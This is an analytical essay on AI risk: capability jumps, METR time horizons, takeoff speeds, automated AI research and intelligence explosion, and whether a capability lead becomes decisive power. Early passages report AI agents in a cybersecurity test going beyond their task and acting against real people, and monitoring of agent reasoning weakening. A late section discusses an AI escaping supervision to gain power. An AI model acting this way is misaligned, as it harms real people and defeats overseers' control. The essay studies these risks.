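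AI models can also do harm without seeking influence, if they mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A search of the company's other transcripts found no other cases as serious. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that year in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls on internet access.

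Tests before release leave many questions unanswered, so developers also monitor AI agents in use, typically by having another AI model review their actions and written reasoning. Christiano worried about this kind of automated check. AISI found that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reasoning that people can read.

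## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

Premise 4 is that AI capability may rise suddenly. People who disagree about it often have different events in mind, because "jump" can mean at least four things:

- In a discontinuity, capability rises far above the previous trend.
- Growth can also be fast but smooth. Each model improves on the last by about as much as the trend implies, but the trend is so steep that a single year changes a great deal.
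- At a threshold, a small gain in ability makes many new tasks possible.
- A hidden jump takes place inside a company, and outsiders see it only when the company releases the model or its results.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. A system can also gain power without becoming more capable, if people give it more control, but premise 4 is only about what AI systems can do.

### Discontinuities in past technologies

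AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for discontinuities in the history of other technologies. It measures each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since five years have passed, the invention arrived 95 years early.

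The researchers counted a discontinuity as moderate if it equalled 10 to 100 years of progress and as large if it equalled more than 100 years. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside it.

The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities were robust. Ten events produced those 14, which appeared in 12 of the trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

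About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump. This is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. The results also depend on how one draws the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if one expects steady growth, but never if one expects growth to keep accelerating.

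Jumps were more common in single features of a product than in its overall performance. Thirteen of 16 measures of single features had a discontinuity of ten years or more, compared with two of six measures of overall performance. Nuclear weapons, for example, clearly brought a jump in energy per kilogram, but it is not clear that they brought one in explosive power per dollar. The samples are small, but they suggest that an AI system is more likely to improve suddenly at one skill than at everything its users care about.

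The study also includes two cases from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in neural networks, didn't reduce errors by that much either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

### Fast growth without a discontinuity

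The best-known measure of general progress in AI agents comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gave AI agents the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The researchers find it by fitting this curve to the model's results:

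chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish much sooner than people do.

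The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Recent growth looks faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings. That is about 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and ten months if it doubles every 89 days. Even if every new model were exactly on trend, the change would be quick compared with most legislation. The European Union took about three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into law.

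If one new model made the whole jump from 16 to 167 hours overnight, AI Impacts' method would count it as a discontinuity of only 14 months, assuming the four-month trend. A ten-year discontinuity would require 30 doublings at once, or a billionfold increase. Hardly anything can qualify as a historic jump on a trend this steep. A forecast that AI will have no discontinuity in this sense could therefore be right even if the changes overwhelm the people who have to respond to them.

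It is also hard to tell whether a particular model is above the trend. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, this is a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been almost no better than its predecessor or more than ten times better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

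The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. A slight improvement in this range can therefore lengthen a model's horizon a lot, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more improvement than going from three minutes to 30.

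The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on such tests with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam's projection from the tests gives a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

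METR agrees that agents do worse on messy work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks in their study, but even those were much neater than an ordinary job. If Naam is right, steep growth on tests overstates how soon AI could run a company. The objection applies less to abilities such as finding flaws in software, where success is easy to check and METR's tasks are closer to real work. Naam's comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which had not published similar data.

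### How long a takeoff would last

According to AI Impacts' summary, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Nearly all the takeoff speeds that researchers now debate are moderate on this scale.

In 2018, Christiano defined slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. Even a four-year doubling would require growth of 19% a year, faster than anything in modern history. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year.

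A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense can therefore feel very quick. A reply to the online post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. If people produce 100 a year, AI produces about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years. Total output roughly doubles over the first four years, from 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past a full doubling. It then doubles again in one year, to 400. This counts as slow, although AI went from 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

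Small differences can also change the label. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced 50, taking the total from 150 to 300. In the four years before that, the total would have grown by only about half, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff would count as fast. Few people preparing for either scenario would notice much difference between the two. The reply's writer had once given fast takeoff a 30% chance and had since raised it to between 40% and 50%.

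Another essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against using economic growth to measure takeoff speed. Output depends on how widely people use AI as well as what it can do. Since most firms have been slow to adopt AI, capability could rise a long way before it had much effect on world output. By Christiano's definition, slow adoption makes a fast takeoff more likely, because highly capable systems might arrive before weaker ones have doubled the economy.

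### Thresholds

Suppose an agent has to get 50 steps right to finish a job, with no chance to correct a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes about 8% of jobs. At 99%, it finishes about 61%. What its developers would see as an improvement of four percentage points would make a nearly useless product useful to customers.

Researchers argued about a similar effect in 2022 and 2023. Some reported that language models abruptly gained "emergent abilities", such as adding long numbers, as developers made the models larger. Others replied that much of the abruptness came from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for an almost correct sum hides gradual progress. Both observations can be true when a skill has to reach a threshold before it is useful. The skill improves gradually, but its usefulness changes suddenly because an accountant has little use for an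 almost correct sum.

Coding agents seem to have crossed a threshold of this kind in late 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software website, treats Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November as a key moment. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve many harder problems. Another programmer, Adam Tornhill, stopped writing code by hand at about that time, after doing so for nearly four decades.

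METR's figures show a less dramatic change. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is a rise of about 50% in three and a half months, slightly slower than the trend since 2023, although the margins of error are wide. Some of the perceived jump also came from people paying more attention, since the Christmas break gave busy programmers time to try the new models.

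Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI will probably cross further important thresholds. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, published online to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more. At 0.99 new neutrons each, 1,000 neutrons would dwindle to almost none after 1,000 rounds, but at 1.01 they would become about 21 million. Adding a little uranium is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

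Yudkowsky and Soares cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that gradual changes can produce a sudden jump in capability. Human brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI might similarly be missing one piece, such as better long-term memory, or might reach the point where AI systems can build better AI systems. They think nobody knows how far away such thresholds are.

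People who expect continuity reply that evolution did not reward early humans for being slightly closer to engineering feats such as space travel, so a large gain could go unused until several abilities came together. AI companies do try to make their models useful, and they compete to find and sell every small improvement, which leaves fewer large gains to discover all at once. Progress in 2025 gave this view some support. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted that companies had greatly expanded their training that year, and that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

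Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this, because a threshold is compatible with any amount of smooth progress beforehand. That makes their argument hard to refute, but also of little use for estimating how likely a threshold is in any particular year. They concede that the comparison with early humans may not apply to AI systems, which had some knowledge of language and science from the start. Their broader case for catastrophe also does not depend on a fast takeoff. They use thresholds mainly to argue that people should act early, because there may be little time left once AI is visibly close to human ability at everything.

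### Hidden jumps and the case of mathematics

METR's public chart can't show a hidden jump, because METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, while horizons double every four months. When it comes out, outsiders comparing it with the company's previous release will see a time horizon nearly three times as long as they expected, even if progress inside the company was smooth. They would be less surprised if a competitor had released something similar in the meantime.

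Outside inspection helps only if the inspectors can publish what they find. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal information for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one of them was that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in the previous year. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time to detect discontinuities, because annual assessments would be too slow. Such monitoring would miss a hidden jump unless it covered unreleased models.

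Mathematics is the clearest recent case of the different kinds of jump overlapping. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science. That suggests a discontinuity in the number of solved problems, but measuring its size by AI Impacts' method would require knowing how many such problems mathematicians used to solve each year.

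AI had been getting better at mathematics for some time before that. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI still struggled with school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top human experts. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the tipping point. These gains did little to raise the number of famous open problems solved, because a model that is almost good enough to solve one adds nothing to the count.

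Once models were good enough, they could work on thousands of problems at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The success rate was only about 9%, and some of the results were partial. But each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so a company could try every problem on a long list and announce hundreds of results on the same day. A mathematician with the same success rate might need a lifetime to produce as many.

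Part of this jump was also hidden. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an internal version of OpenAI's next major model had already solved ten open problems by August. The October results also came from an unreleased model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Mathematicians outside the company could see what these models had solved before they could test the models.

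The number of solved problems cannot show whether the models' underlying ability also rose above its trend. To test that, researchers would have to give successive models the same problems and the same amount of computing, and compare their success rates. But even if every model was exactly on trend, mathematicians had only 15 months to adapt between the Olympiad results and the release of hundreds of solutions to open problems.

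## Whether automated AI research could cause a jump

Many researchers expect AI progress to speed up because AI systems are taking over the work of improving AI. This is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and it is the main reason people give for expecting a sudden rise in capability.

### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. In the feedback loop that would cause it, a company's AI systems write code, run experiments and find a way to get the same results from less computing power. The company can then run more AI researchers on its existing computers, or train a more capable one, and so find the next improvement sooner.

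Better chips could create a similar feedback loop, but they take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use better software almost immediately. Most of the debate is therefore about software alone, on the assumption that a company's stock of chips hardly changes.

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that is a day's work for a human researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way, so the number could be between two million and 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. But OpenAI would have to stop serving its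 customers to use all this capacity for research, and the estimate holds only if AI systems as good as top researchers cost about as much to run as current ones.

Other technologies have helped improve themselves without causing an explosion. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, for example, but people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because it may take over a growing share of the research, so each improvement would speed up more of the process.

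### When the loop speeds up

Improvements also become harder to find. Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that researchers can find each idea only once. For example, AI developers have already improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data. Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether the workforce or the difficulty of the work grows faster.

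Economists describe this balance with a number, r, the returns to research effort. r is the number of times software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research on AI software would make the software about 2.8 times as efficient.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

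2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months or so. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the formula gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 65 months | 20 years |
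| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 17 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in r determines whether that gain takes two decades or less than two years.

The calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, that they never run short of data or of computing power for experiments, and that r stays constant. The last assumption must eventually fail, because a constant r of 1.5 would produce infinitely many doublings within 22 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

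### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill. Chan and colleagues report that it compares past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them, and that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. If a company kept its models private for a year at that speed, its next release would show outsiders about ten years of progress at today's rate, which is roughly the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

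In the averages that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so one would expect progress to be less than twice as fast. Tadepalli's model rules out anything more than twice as fast. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed of progress, with the same average r of about 1.4, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

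The uncertainty about r matters much more. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some software improvements work much better on large models than on small ones, so part of the progress attributed to software may have depended on the extra hardware. That would make the estimates of r too high for a period when the number of chips hardly changes.

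Other errors could make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Counting authors also misses people in neighbouring fields who contribute ideas. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, which is little evidence of whether they would work during an explosion.

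### Experiments, data and training time

Even if r is above 1, automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments use computing power. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. However, human researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

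Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, developers have partly avoided this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. This method suits AI research well, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether a small model learns faster. It suits biology less well, because automating the research doesn't make cells grow faster. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are far better than people at software long before they are far better at medicine.

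Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. The longest training runs last three months or more, so a company that started each model from scratch could make only about four generations a year, however quickly it had new ideas. That process could not produce the 17-day doubling in the table. Companies could instead keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these shortcuts could speed up progress.

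### Tasks that AI cannot do

A few tasks that only people can do could also limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so research could become at most ten times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the remaining work.

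Tadepalli builds this limit into a model of AI research. In the usual model, researchers are interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a company gets per unit of computing power on those tasks.

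An explosion requires rapid progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, a company might have a huge number of AI programmers waiting for a few people to decide which projects to pursue. If only capability improves, AI can choose the projects too, but the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation if the share of work that only people can do shrinks quickly enough.

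An explosion requires returns to research effort above 1 for both kinds of progress. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based partly on the growth of METR's time horizons. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each uncertain number at random from its plausible range.

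Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements could change the result greatly.

Tadepalli's 49% covers any acceleration that sustains itself, even a very slow one, and not only a sudden jump. In the simple formula, with returns of 1.07, each doubling of software efficiency would take only about 4% less time than the one before, and progress would need about 51 doublings to become ten times as fast. Software would by then be more than a quadrillion times as efficient as today, which is probably far beyond any physical limit. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require, so the true chance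 of a jump could be lower still. On the other hand, the model holds the number of chips and human researchers constant, although companies are adding both.

### How much research AI already does

Both models depend on how much of the research AI can do, and that share has been rising quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, but Anthropic also estimated that Claude completed about 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models, and people still did or closely supervised about three-quarters of the work.

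AI systems are also starting to do more than routine work. In one early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. On one problem in AI safety research, AI systems have found better solutions than human experts did. But GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

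AI could do a quarter of research tasks without making research any faster, if checking the results took people as long as doing the tasks themselves. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, but AI may write longer programs to do the same work. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

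Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. In August 2025, METR started one to compare how quickly software developers work with and without AI. METR (2026) reported the following February that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate how useful it is. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

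Surveying staff is easier but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. METR said that the sample was small, that the questions were not detailed enough, and that its own earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment* tried to measure the pace of progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

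METR estimates that progress was twice as fast in the year from October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. From October 2025, scores on this index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

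Different reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's best models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

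METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

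Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. This material might not have settled the matter anyway, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers have to trust that this did not influence its conclusions.

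Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said that a speedup above two was plausible. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

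Outsiders might have missed most of this acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress took one step up, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

### What forecasters concluded

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that capability depends on both better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that software progress has become two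 to three times as fast.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, progress increases with the square root of their speed. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple the pace of software progress. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally, although METR has warned about relying on such reports.

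Cotra notes that if this acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year. But her own calculation gives a reason for caution: if researchers are already working ten times as fast and the speed of progress has only doubled, limited experiments and harder problems are offsetting most of the benefit. If the speed of software progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, doubling it again would require them to work another four times as fast, even before allowing for the harder problems.

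The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also changed its mind because of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The estimate put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion.

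The group forecasts when AI will become what it calls a superhuman AI researcher. At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the authors now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

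The group used several methods to reach this estimate. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement, their ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on the share of work that AI leads gives late 2027, and doing the same with staff reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. The group also ran its main forecasting model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Half of these produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, but that date moved later when the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

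The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company. Keeping only futures that match METR's figure also means relying on cases that were very unlikely under the model, and whatever made the model wrong about the present could also make its forecasts wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. They had not worked out why their earlier forecasts were wrong.

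### Reasons to doubt an explosion

Progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new method like this can raise the rate of progress for a while without starting a feedback loop. However, reasoning models do not easily explain METR's result. OpenAI introduced its first one in September 2024, so most of METR's earlier period already includes their effect.

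Before METR's report, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's jump in capability might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's findings count against both parts of this explanation, though its evidence on the second is mostly redacted. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's later view that Anthropic's own data point to Claude leading its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

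Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the earlier gains it had identified in Claude Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance. If so, either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months or METR's 80% figure is too high. The first is possible, since the share of work that Claude led also rose very quickly in that period. Experts have also underestimated AI's effect on the speed of progress before. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

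The more basic objection is that acceleration during automation is weak evidence of what happens afterwards. As AI takes over more of the research, that alone increases the effective workforce, so progress can speed up even if r is below 1. Once AI does all the research, this source of growth ends, and progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. METR's assessment did not settle whether it is.

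Even so, a temporary acceleration could be large enough to matter. Suppose r is only 0.7, but full automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. In the simple model, the first doubling of software efficiency would take about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take longer than the last, until progress fell back to its old rate. Before then, software would double in efficiency eight times in about 13 months, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

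## From a lead in capability to power

A company whose AI made years of progress in a few months would be far ahead of its rivals in capability. Premise 5 is that whoever holds such a lead can turn it into power before others respond. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay series, much thinking about AI policy rests on this assumption.

Bostrom calls a strategic advantage decisive if it is enough for complete world domination. How much technology that takes depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a weapon that could have secured world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require safety from present and future attacks, in which case a country with the world's best AI would fall short if a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

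An AI system might cause a catastrophe without ever dominating anyone, for example by destroying civilisation along with the power stations the system ran on. But Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of human extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

### Who would hold the advantage

An AI system acting for itself would start with no property or legal rights, and would run on computers that somebody else could switch off. It would have to escape supervision or get people to act for it. Even if it succeeded, people would not automatically lose what it gained. For example, a system that secretly made a fortune would have some power, but most people's lives could go on as before. Bales argues that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment, such as humanity losing its say in how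 civilisation develops, would require AI systems to become extremely powerful.

Even a company with a lead in AI operates in a country whose government has police and soldiers. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. To gain lasting power, the company would need the government to help it or to notice too late. If its managers no longer understood or controlled their AI, the company's lead might be only nominal.

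A state needs the least additional power, since it already has an army, a territory and the right to tax. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. If the state's AI did what its leaders wanted, some people would dominate others. That could permanently disempower most of humanity, but it would not be a takeover by AI.

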